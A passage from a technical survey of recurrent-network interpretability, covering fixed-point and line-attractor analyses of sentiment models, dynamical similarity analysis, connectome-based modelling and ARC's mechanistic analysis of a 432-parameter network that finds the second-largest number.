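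Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested the linear approximation. When they linearized the network around the nearest fixed point, the error in predicting the next state was around 10%. These errors built up over many steps, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original. But a linear model trained on the task from scratch was only around 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the poor result came from errors in the approximation, not because the task required anything more complex than adding.

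The same pattern appeared in nearly all of the architectures and datasets, although the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. A bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, scored 88.53% on IMDB, higher than any of the four networks. On Yelp it scored 93.37%, while the GRU reached 95.84%. Word counts therefore did not fully explain the accuracy of the better Yelp networks, and the researchers suspected that phrases such as "not bad" accounted for the difference.

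### "Not" and "extremely"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied what a GRU trained on Yelp reviews does beyond counting positive and negative words. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, its accuracy fell by about 4%, to near that of the bag-of-words model. The count of positive and negative words along the line attractor would be much the same in any order, so the network had to be using word order as well.

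They began with a toy language in which they knew the right answer at every word. Five ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They trained networks to report the running total of the word values in random 50-word reviews. These networks also had a line attractor, but the two modifiers moved the state off the line instead of along it. The displacement lasted one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", matching the number of words each one modifies. Deleting the component of the displacement in one fast-decaying mode destroyed the effect of "extremely", and deleting the component in a pair of oscillating modes destroyed the effect of "not".

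A model with two numbers illustrates how moving off the line can change a word's meaning. Let s be the running total and m the distance from the line, with

s' = s + (1 − 2m)x and m' = 0.7m + n,

where x is the value of the current word and n is 1 for "not" and 0 for every other word. On the line, m = 0, so "bad" (x = −1) lowers the total by 1. Immediately after "not", m = 1 and "bad" raises the total by 1. With one neutral word in between, m has decayed to 0.7 and "bad" adds only 0.4. The input Jacobian for s is 1 − 2m, so it depends on a number that has no direct effect on the total.

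The modifiers in real reviews were not labelled, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed each of the 10,000 most common words to the network at a point on the line and measured how much the input Jacobian changed. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" produced large changes, as did some less obvious words, including "zero", "two" and "poisoning". The state left the line after "not" or "extremely" and took about 5 to 10 steps to return.

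They then collected the states that followed all the modifiers and looked for the directions these states shared, apart from the line. Two directions, which form a plane, accounted for 96.2% of the variance. The states after negators lay on one side of this plane and those after intensifiers on the other. Displacements in the plane faded with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. "Zero" and "five" moved the state only along the faster direction, which suits phrases like "zero stars", where the word being modified comes next.

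To check that the network uses these directions, they removed the state's component in the modifier subspace, expanded to include a third direction, at every step. Accuracy fell to the level for shuffled reviews, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. On individual test sentences, the network still counted positive and negative words but no longer responded to the modifiers.

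The same tools explained why the learned starting state was far from the line. There, it acted like the word "extremely" and gave extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing this displacement lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews. The last words also counted for more, because each word's effect on the prediction is large at first and takes about 50 steps to settle.

Finally, they added the mechanism to the bag-of-words model. In the most complete version, 400 modifier words each switched on additional word weights, whose influence faded exponentially, and the beginning and end of the text had their own weights. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU, which closed just over 90% of the gap between the two models. The proposed mechanism is therefore enough to account for most of the difference. This does not prove that the GRU does the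 same calculation, since the simple model learned its weights from the reviews, but the removal experiment is evidence that the GRU uses the mechanism. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace and hardly distinguished "not awesome" from "awesome".

### What a probe or a plot would have missed

A probe trained to predict sentiment from the GRU's state would have worked well. It would have found a direction close to the line and correctly shown that the network stores its current sentiment estimate there. But it would not have shown how long that estimate lasts without new evidence. It would probably also have missed the modifier directions, because a state just after "not" is neither positive nor negative. In the two-number model, the probe would find s and miss m.

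A plot of the top two principal components would also have missed the modifier directions, which lay outside those components. PCA ranks directions by variance, and the brief displacements caused by a small number of words add little variance compared with the long movement along the line. Plotting more components could have revealed the displacements, but not that they reverse the effect of the next word.

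Static methods could have found part of this. A probe for whether the previous word was a negator would probably have succeeded, but someone would have had to think of looking for that first. A sparse autoencoder might have isolated a direction that is active only after negators, and a researcher could then have tested its effect by altering it. The first fixed-point study also missed the mechanism, because it computed the input Jacobian only on the line. Comparing input Jacobians at different states that the network visits revealed the mechanism.

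### When the input drives the network

The standard search sets the input to zero, which suits a network that spends most of its time near a resting state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, give an example where this assumption fails. They trained ReLU networks of 50 to 200 units to turn random noise into output sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model, a random process that jumps between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs.

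Without input, every trajectory went to a single fixed point rather than to a separate attractor for each hidden state, and linearizing around that point explained very little. With noise as input, the state moved around a closed orbit. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with one output, and crossed quickly from one to the next. The orbit's radius grew in proportion to the variance of the noise, so this structure was a property of the network driven by noise, and a search without input would not find it.

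Torre and colleagues instead started many short, noisy simulations from points throughout the visited region, measured how long the output stayed the same, and computed Jacobians at those points. In the slow regions, where the output stayed the same for more than 8 steps on average, nearly all directions were stable. Just downstream, a few directions became unstable, and beyond that zone the state crossed to the next region regardless of the noise. In the network that imitated a two-state model, two groups of three units triggered the crossings. When the researchers silenced those units, the state stayed trapped in one region.

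A constant input can simply be included in F when minimizing q. Sussillo and Barak did this for the network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of its orbit, with two unstable directions, and the eigenvalues there predicted the frequency well even though the state never came near the point. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends this approach to sentences, for networks that sort users' requests into seven classes. It first finds the fixed points under constant input, then linearizes around them, and finally considers how a changing input affects the dynamics.

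*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) computes a new fixed point at every step of the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps. The fixed point moves at each step, and the network's state lands almost exactly on the previous one. All of these fixed points were stable, but so were those of an untrained network, so the stability comes from the architecture and is not evidence of learning.

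Fixed points can also exist without taking part in the computation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) studies a task in which a cue determines which of two noisy inputs the network must add up. Networks trained in the usual way consistently form two line attractors, one for each cue. Another network solved the task without moving along slow points. It had unstable fixed points with oscillating modes, but did not use them, at least directly, to hold the running total. Fixed points therefore provide a hypothesis about the mechanism, which researchers still need to compare with the real trajectories or test, as Sussillo and Barak did with their pulses.

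### Points that the search misses

Minimizing q from a sample of states can miss fixed points, and it gives only approximate positions for those it finds. ReLU networks allow an exact search, which checks each mask of active units in turn. The two-unit network with W = [[½, −1], [1, ½]] and a constant input of 1 to each unit is small enough to search by hand.

If both units are active, solving the linear equation gives the candidate (−0.4, 1.2), but an active unit cannot have a negative value, so this is not a fixed point. Only unit 2's value is positive, which suggests trying the case where it alone is active. The solution is then (0, 2), and putting it back into the update confirms that unit 1 stays off and unit 2 stays at 2. Neither of the two remaining combinations gives a consistent answer, so (0, 2) is the network's only fixed point under this input. A search that minimizes q could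 find this point but could not rule out others.

SCYFI, an algorithm by Eisenmann and colleagues, follows the same steps. It starts from a random combination of signs and solves for a candidate. If the candidate's signs don't match that combination, it moves to the one they do match. It also finds cycles, in which the state returns to its starting value after k steps. With M units, there are roughly 2^(Mk) possible combinations, but in two-unit networks the number SCYFI had to examine grew only linearly with k. In a network trained on voltage recordings from a rodent neuron, it found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. The standard search would miss this cycle because none of its 39 states is a fixed point.

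SCYFI will almost surely find every fixed point and cycle it searches for if it restarts enough times, but the number of restarts needed isn't known in advance. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that it is fast under certain conditions, including small weight norms. Norms that small also rule out a second fixed point and any longer cycles. For networks that may have several fixed points or longer cycles, where a search is most needed, the evidence that SCYFI is fast comes from experiments.

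Even a complete list of fixed points does not show which starting states lead to which attractor. The boundary between starting states that lead to different attractors is often the stable manifold of a saddle, which is the set of states that converge to that saddle. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, introduced an algorithm that traces these manifolds. The algorithm can also establish that a network is chaotic by finding points where a saddle's stable manifold crosses its unstable one.

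### Far from any fixed point

Smith and colleagues proposed switching between many linearizations to keep the approximation accurate along a whole trajectory. Their method, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, trains the recurrent network together with an auxiliary network that takes the current state at each step and outputs a nearby point to linearize around. Training penalizes points that are not approximately fixed points, as well as any gap between the linear and nonlinear trajectories.

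On a three-bit memory task like Sussillo and Barak's, the resulting linear system could run for a whole trial without restarting. Its error was much smaller than that of standard linearization, even though the standard method restarted from the true state at every step. Smith and colleagues also used the method in a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The auxiliary network's outputs varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough to describe the movements.

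However, this kind of training can change the mechanism it is supposed to explain. Ordinary networks solved the memory task with stable points at the eight memories and saddles between them, whereas the jointly trained networks had eight barely stable points and no saddles. When Smith and colleagues started the joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network, its solution changed in the same way. Joint training caused no dramatic change on a task of adding up one of two inputs. The method is therefore better suited to building a network that is easy to analyse than to explaining one already in use.

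### Networks with only a few nonlinear units

Researchers can also limit the nonlinearity from the start. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) trained networks in which only P units have a ReLU and the rest are linear. With P = 2, the network has at most four linear regions, and a researcher can record which one it occupies at each step.

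On IMDB reviews, accuracy did not differ significantly between P = 0 and P = 100. One slow mode, with an eigenvalue near 1, accounted for 98% of the variance, which agrees with the 2019 study. The task was easier in one respect, because the networks received ready-made word vectors that separate positive from negative words. Brenner and Koppe point out that their linear networks have a line attractor only in a functional sense, because each has a single fixed point with one very slow mode. A linear network also adds up the effects of "not" and "bad" separately, so it cannot use "not" to reverse "bad". Its good performance on IMDB fits the earlier finding that a bag-of-words model did at least as well as recurrent networks on those reviews.

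Other tasks needed nonlinearity, though often very little. In one task, the network receives a stream of random numbers and must add the two that are marked. Brenner and Koppe proved that a linear version of their network cannot do this, but they found that adding a single ReLU unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude. With two ReLU units, the network drifted slowly within one linear region until a marked number arrived. It then entered another region for that step, which shifted its state by the right amount, and returned to the slow drift.

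In a copying task, the network had to repeat eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps. Networks with just one nonlinear unit, a ReLU, often recalled the sequence perfectly, and fully nonlinear networks did worst. In the successful network examined, the state moved along a complicated cycle during the delay instead of settling into a separate attractor for each sequence. The sequence determined where the state joined the cycle, so its position at the end of the delay identified the symbols to repeat.

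## Same behaviour from different wiring: many trained networks and nervous systems

A mechanism found in one trained network may be an accident of its random starting weights. The sentiment networks are some evidence against this, since nearly all of them formed a line attractor, though there were only a few. To find out which properties come from the task, researchers train many networks on it and check whether the weights, the geometry of the activations (how the states lie in state space, regardless of their order) or the dynamics stay the same.

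### Thousands of networks on three tasks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory task, the sine-wave task and a task in which a cue tells the network which of two noisy inputs to add up. The networks covered the four architectures of the sentiment study, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, with 30 random starts for each combination.

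To compare geometry, they gave pairs of networks the same inputs and applied singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method keeps the directions in which each network's states vary most, then finds the linear transformations that maximise the correlation between the two sets of states. Even after this alignment, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function on all three tasks.

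The dynamics were more uniform. For the memory task, the researchers found each network's fixed points, restarted the network 100 times from just beside each one, and counted which fixed points it went to. They used the counts to make a graph of the transition probabilities between fixed points. These graphs were very similar for all the architectures and activation functions, with eight attractors linked by saddles. The sine-wave networks also had similar dynamics, with one slightly unstable fixed point per input frequency, as Sussillo and Barak had found.

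The networks were less alike on the adding task. Every architecture had an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of the fixed points along it differed between tanh and ReLU networks. The vanilla RNN stored the running total in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated architectures spread it over many modes with eigenvalues near 1. Depending on the question, these could count as one mechanism, because both kinds of network add up evidence along a line, or as two, because deleting one mode would erase the total in the vanilla RNN but only part of it in an LSTM.

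Maheswaranathan and colleagues also applied SVCCA to untrained networks, which cannot do the task. A trained network could resemble an untrained one more closely than a trained one with a different activation function. A high score on this geometric measure is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

Some of the agreement in dynamics is unsurprising, because a network that has to hold any of eight memories until the next pulse more or less needs eight stable states, whatever its architecture. The graph comparison also requires equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers left out networks whose number differed from the most common one. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they were the ones most likely to have worked differently.

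### Comparing dynamics from recorded activity

A fixed-point search needs the update rule, which nobody has for a brain. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), proposed a method that needs only recorded trajectories, called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It has three steps:

1. **Delay embedding.** Replace each recorded state with a longer list that also contains several of the states before it.
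2. **Linear fit.** Compress these lists to a manageable number of coordinates and find the matrix that best predicts the next list from the present one. Do this for both systems, giving matrices A and B.
3. **Comparison.** Find the rotation or reflection C that brings the two matrices closest together:

d(A, B) = min over C of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖.

The delays help with the pendulum because two successive positions show which way it is moving. For a small swing of frequency ω, the positions obey x(t+1) = 2cos(ω)·x(t) − x(t−1), so the last two positions determine the next one exactly, but the latest alone does not. For nonlinear systems, more delays can make a single matrix a good approximation over the whole region that the trajectories visit, not only near one point.

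In the third step, C⁻¹ translates a state of the first system into the coordinates of the second, B updates it, and C translates the result back. If the result always matches A's update of the same state, the distance is zero. This is the same test of equivalence as in the mathematical argument above, except that the translation must be a rotation or reflection.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on cases where they knew the right answer. They trained 240 networks on the three-bit memory task and measured the distance between every pair. A simple classifier could identify a network's architecture from distances based on geometry, but its accuracy was close to chance with DSA distances, as expected if the networks share one pattern of attractors.

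They also built the opposite case, with three small models of decision-making. One had two attractors, one had a line attractor and one had a single stable point. They tuned the inputs so that all three models followed the same average trajectories. The geometric measure could not distinguish the models, but DSA distinguished them almost perfectly. The comparison was not quite even, because the geometric measure received averaged trajectories and DSA received single noisy runs. Noise pushes a system off its usual path, and whether it returns distinguishes an attractor from a line of fixed points, but averaging removes that information.

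The remaining tests used a model whose stable states form a ring, like the brain circuit that tracks head direction. When Ostrow and colleagues bent the ring without breaking it, the DSA distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to π. They then compared an open line of stable states with versions that came progressively closer to a closed ring. The distance stayed near zero until the ring was almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2.

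### How far to trust the distance

Restricting C to rotations and reflections makes the distance easier to compute, but two systems can be equivalent through a mapping that bends state space. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that DSA can therefore overestimate or underestimate how different two systems are.

Their simplest example is a number x that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards ½ at every step. They rewrote this system in wavy coordinates, which changes the numbers but not the dynamics, so the DSA distance between the two versions should have stayed at zero. With an adjustment for the size of the matrices, it rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the waves grew. In another test, they described the same set of systems with two different families of functions. The distances between systems should have followed the same pattern as when they described both systems in each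 comparison with one family, but for DSA the two patterns had a correlation of only 0.67.

They also give a mathematical example of the opposite error, in which two systems with different dynamics have exact, infinite-dimensional linear descriptions that differ only by a rotation. One system has four fixed points and the other has six, so no relabelling of states could turn one into the other. The example concerns the ideal that DSA approximates, and it does not show how often the error would occur with trained networks and finite data.

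Godara and colleagues propose an alternative that accepts a matrix C only if it comes from a relabelling of states. In the example with wavy coordinates, its distance never exceeded about 0.08, and in the test with two families of functions, its correlation was 0.98. But they gave it a set of relabellings that included the correct one, which nobody knows in advance for two trained networks. They also tested it only on systems whose state is a single number. For now, their work is more useful as a caution about DSA distances than as a replacement for them.

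A matrix fitted only to a network's activity mixes the effects of the network's internal rule and its inputs, so two networks with the same rule can appear different if they receive different inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version of the method that separates these effects before comparing the networks.

### Dynamics vary as well

In a Kempner Institute study, Ann Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: holding several bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training each network once it reached a fixed error, so all the networks on a task performed about equally well. They then measured how much 50 networks trained under the same conditions differed in dynamics (using DSA), in weights, and in their errors when a trial or delay lasted twice as long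 as in training.

Networks that differed only in their random initialization had measurably different dynamics. To estimate how much of the DSA distance between them was measurement noise, the researchers split a single network's trajectories in two and compared the halves. The distance between halves was about 0.012 for the simplest memory task. Across the tasks, separately trained networks were about ten times as far apart as halves of the same network.

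The ten-fold gap may overstate the difference, though. Both halves came from the same network, so they shared its coordinates. If DSA is as sensitive to coordinates as Godara and colleagues found, two networks with equivalent dynamics could also have scored well above this noise level. Comparing each network with a relabelled copy of itself would have been a stricter control.

The more interesting results concern what makes networks agree:

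| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simple weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra answer. The effect on dynamics fits Cao and Yamins's hypothesis that fewer solutions can satisfy a harder task. The same trends in dynamics and weights appeared in gated networks, on the one task where the researchers tried them, and in networks trained to predict a chaotic system. Representational similarity, measured with SVCCA, did not consistently follow these trends.

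They argue that harder tasks force networks to move further from their random starting points, which leaves the networks' weights further apart. The measure of weight difference is calculated after searching for the best reordering of the units, but it ignores the sign reversals that also leave a tanh network's behaviour unchanged, so it can report a difference between two equivalent networks. It also doesn't divide by the size of the weights, so part of the increase on harder tasks may come from larger weights.

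Feature learning is the degree to which training changes a network's internal features rather than leaving them as they were at random initialization. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but made their errors on longer trials vary more. The study attributes this partly to overfitting. The result is a problem for predicting a network's behaviour from its dynamics, because the similarity seen under training conditions did not extend to conditions just outside them.

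Other studies suggest that the number of distinct solutions is limited. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes under a simplified description. A network's activity on familiar inputs partly predicted its class. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms of different speeds developed several internal arrangements for the same task. In most training runs, a fairly independent group of units produced the slow theta rhythm. The study therefore recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many runs.

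Researchers can also search for unusual solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* does this by training one network, then training another with a penalty whenever its activity is linearly predictable from that of the first, and so on. On every task in the study, the later networks kept track of information using continually changing patterns of activity instead of fixed-point attractors and slow regions. In some difficult conditions outside the training range, they performed better than networks with the usual solutions.

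So the uniform fixed points reported in 2019 result partly from how networks are ordinarily trained, not only from the tasks. This does not contradict the argument that holding a bit indefinitely requires two attractors, because a network only has to hold the bit until the trial ends, and an attractor can be a cycle instead of a fixed point. But it means an analyst cannot infer a network's mechanism from its task, or from another network that does the same task.

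### Nervous systems with known wiring

Animals also solve the same problems with circuits that differ in detail. Neuroscientists recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys and mice and found that individuals of the same species had similar neural dynamics when they behaved similarly. Using artificial networks, they showed that similar behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for similar dynamics.

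The classic demonstration that circuit parameters can vary comes from a small group of neurons that produces a steady rhythm in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, with different connection strengths and cell properties. Among the circuits they selected by rhythm, widely different combinations of these parameters produced virtually indistinguishable activity. Little can therefore be inferred about the parameters from the rhythm, and two healthy animals could have quite different values.

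Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked whether networks with the same wiring must have the same activity. A connectome maps the connections in a nervous system but usually leaves out properties of the cells, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. In their simulations, a "teacher" network stands for the real circuit, and a "student" has the same connection weights but unknown cell properties, which are trained to reproduce the teacher's activity. The weights alone often left the activity largely undetermined. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons made the student's activity match the teacher's, including in unrecorded neurons.

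This is weaker evidence about artificial networks than it may appear. All of an artificial network's parameters are known, including those that correspond to cell properties, so there is no uncertainty about how each unit responds, unlike in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student network. Anyone with access to the parameters can run the network on any input, and only needs to find out which inputs and states are typical.

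### A simulated fish with a known answer

A simulation in which every connection and input is known allows a more useful comparison. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) uses a virtual zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. Of the 36 units in its circuit, eight receive signals from the eyes, 24 combine those signals, and four drive swimming and turning.

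They first used the circuit's true update rule to predict future activity from past activity, with the visual input set to zero. The predictions were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Without input, the true circuit settles to rest, whereas constant stimulation kept it active in the recordings. When they included the visual input, the error fell to the limit of numerical precision. The complete rule was therefore of little use for prediction without the inputs that the circuit normally receives.

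They then had a language model write and refine programs that predict the circuit's activity. In one search, the language model received no information about the wiring. In the other, it received a map of which units connect to which, without the strengths. Lueckmann and colleagues took the most accurate program from each search and compared it with the true circuit:

| Error | Without wiring information | With wiring information |
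|---|---|---|
| Activity, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Activity, new stimulus | 0.14 | 0.00027 |
| Effect of each unit on the others, one step ahead | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Activity lies between 0 and 1, so both programs were almost perfect on familiar stimuli. On a new pattern of stripes, the program written without wiring information failed. It used a shortcut, computing the next state of the middle group of units from that group's last state, although these units have no such connections in the real circuit. Its error on the stripes was unusually large, as the median errors among the 50 best programs from each search were 0.008 and 0.0003. The gap in one-step effects was about as large for the 50 programs as for the single best ones.

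The one-step score averages Jacobians at 11 artificial states, in which all 36 units are equally active and there is no input. Averaging avoids relying on one state where a unit might be saturated, but none of the 11 comes from the fish's normal activity, and all of them describe the circuit at rest. When the fish swims, the units that receive visual signals respond more slowly, although the wiring stays the same. They move 1% of the way towards their target at each step while the fish rests and 0.2% while it swims, which gives time constants of about 100 and 500 steps. The score at rest cannot show whether a program has learned the slower setting. The recovery tests add information because they follow the circuit for 256 steps in each condition.

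Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that a wiring diagram without connection strengths is enough to recover the mechanism, but they also told the language model that the middle group depends only on the visual group's present activity, and that swimming acts as a switch on the visual group's dynamics. The result supports combining structure with activity, but it may overstate what a real connectome would achieve by itself. The experiment also assumed that every unit is visible, leaving partial recordings to future work.

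### Attractors that the real system lacks

Recordings cover only a tiny fraction of most neural circuits, so researchers often train a recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity and then search that network for fixed points, assuming that it works like the brain. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using simulated circuits whose mechanism they knew. A network fitted to only some of the neurons could acquire attractors that the true circuit did not have, even though the individual units followed the same equations in both.

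Two units are enough to show how this can come about. Suppose that unit 1 receives random input and passes its activity to unit 2:

h₁' = 0.9h₁ + noise and h₂' = 0.9h₂ + h₁.

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the time constant is 9.5 steps and there is no long-term memory. Suppose a researcher records only unit 2 and fits the rule h₂' = c·h₂. With plenty of data, the best value of c is 1.8/1.81, or about 0.994, which corresponds to a time constant of 180 steps. The fitted rule predicts that unit 2 would keep 57% of a disturbance after 100 steps, but it would actually keep less than 0.003%. The fitted c is too high because unit 1 tends to push unit 2 in the same direction for several steps in a row, which looks like memory within unit 2 when unit 1 isn't recorded. A researcher who found such an eigenvalue in a larger model might well report a line attractor.

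In this example, one delay solves the problem. Predicting unit 2 from its last two values gives the rule x(t+1) = 1.8x(t) − 0.81x(t−1), whose eigenvalues are both 0.9. DSA uses delays for this reason, though real recordings are noisier and the number of hidden influences is unknown.

A researcher can also find out by disturbing the system. If unit 2 returns to its normal course within a few dozen steps of a brief push, its time constant is not 180. More passive recordings of unit 2 would not change how well the one-value rule fits.

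Reconstructions carry risks besides false attractors. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that, in circuits where many neurons jointly compute with a few variables, a reconstruction from very few neurons can be far from the truth, even if the researcher already knows the equations. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models on the standard equations for how a nerve cell fires, giving them only the current into the cell and its voltage. A model that recovered the cell's hidden states had not necessarily recovered the rule by which they change.

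Researchers can compute an artificial network's Jacobian directly from its actual update rule, so they don't need to fit a substitute model. The danger of relying on a fitted model returns when an analysis keeps only part of the state, such as a few principal components or one token's vector in a transformer, and fits a model to how that part moves. An attractor found this way is a hypothesis about the full network. Researchers can test it by moving the full state away from the supposed attractor and checking whether it returns as the network runs.

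## A 432-parameter network examined both ways

Researchers who read weights and researchers who follow trajectories usually study different networks, which makes their results hard to compare. One exception is a 432-parameter recurrent network from *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, released in January 2026. ARC analysed this network mainly through its weights. Readers of Jacob Hilton's accompanying post then followed the network's states step by step and reported their findings in the comments.

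The models in the collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Hilton argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones.

### The task and the standard of explanation

The network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second-largest. For the shorter sequence 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.9, the answer would be the fourth position. The network has 16 ReLU units, which start at zero and follow the update

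h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h(t) + W_hi x(t)).

W_hi holds 16 weights from the input to the units, and W_hh holds 256 weights between the units. W_oh uses 160 weights to turn the final state into ten scores, one for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. On sequences of independent numbers from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the network is right 95.3% of the time.

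By ARC's standard, an explanation of this network is a "mechanistic estimate" of its accuracy, deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from examples. Before any analysis, the estimate would be 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts this approach with sampling, using a model that outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Sampling gives an average output of 1. If a rough analysis of the model's structure predicted an average of 0, a mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known outputs as 1 and all the others as 0, unless the structure gave a reason to expect more ones.

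To be good enough, the estimate has to be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. This is difficult because the network takes so little computation to run. One sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can run 10,000 sequences in a fraction of a second and typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. Because an estimate for a single network could also be right by luck, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

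ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, the unpredictable facts about the weights that must be checked for an explanation, and adds any surprise that remains in the result. For a full understanding, the total should not exceed the bits of optimization used to select the model.

### Networks small enough to check region by region

ARC began with smaller networks trained on shorter sequences:

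| Units | Numbers to read | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained? | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Yes | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly | 99% (with 22 units) |

The hand-built version of the smallest network solves the task with two units, using the weights W_hi = (1, −1), W_hh = [[−1, 1], [1, −1]] and W_oh = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. After reading x₁ and x₂, the first unit holds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the second holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score for position 1 is therefore x₂ − x₁, and the score for position 2 is x₁ − x₂. The network picks position 1 exactly when x₁ is the smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two.

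The trained version is slightly inexact. ARC rescaled its units so that both input weights became 1 or −1, which does not change its outputs. The plane of possible inputs (x₁, x₂) then divides into six regions. In each region, a fixed set of units is active at each step, and the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1 equals a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, with positive a₁ and a₂. In four regions, the relative size of a₁ and a₂ guarantees the right answer. The other two regions lie across the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where a₁ and a₂ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

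This small difference puts the network's decision boundary about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the diagonal in each of those two regions. A pair of independent Gaussian numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the combined angle, 1/2,048 of a radian, divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of sequences to give a comparable estimate.

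The surprise totals about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about this many bits to select the network but did not measure the number directly, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

This analysis uses both the weights and the distribution of inputs, and it covers every operating regime because there are only six. The 32-parameter network already has too many regions for ARC to accept a complete list as an adequate explanation. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights, and its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The 432-parameter network, with 16 units and ten steps, has up to 2^160 combinations of active and inactive units. Many can never occur, but checking every region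 is still impractical.

### Running maxima

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for small groups of units that receive little input from the rest. After rescaling, it found that units 2 and 4 form such a pair, with approximately these updates:

h₂' = ReLU(h₂ + h₄) and h₄' = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄).

The pair keeps track of the largest number so far. To see this, let R be the sum h₂ + h₄. Neither unit can be negative, so h₂' is simply R. The identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b turns the second update into

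h₄' = max(x, R) − R.

Adding the two gives R' = max(x, R). Since R starts at zero, it is always the largest of zero and the numbers read so far. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

Units 6 and 7 read from this pair. Their updates are approximately h₆' = ReLU(h₂ − x) and h₇' = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x). By the same identity, unit 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 holds the same quantity, except that its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest one. With the idealised weights, the short example gives these values:

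| Latest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Running maximum | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

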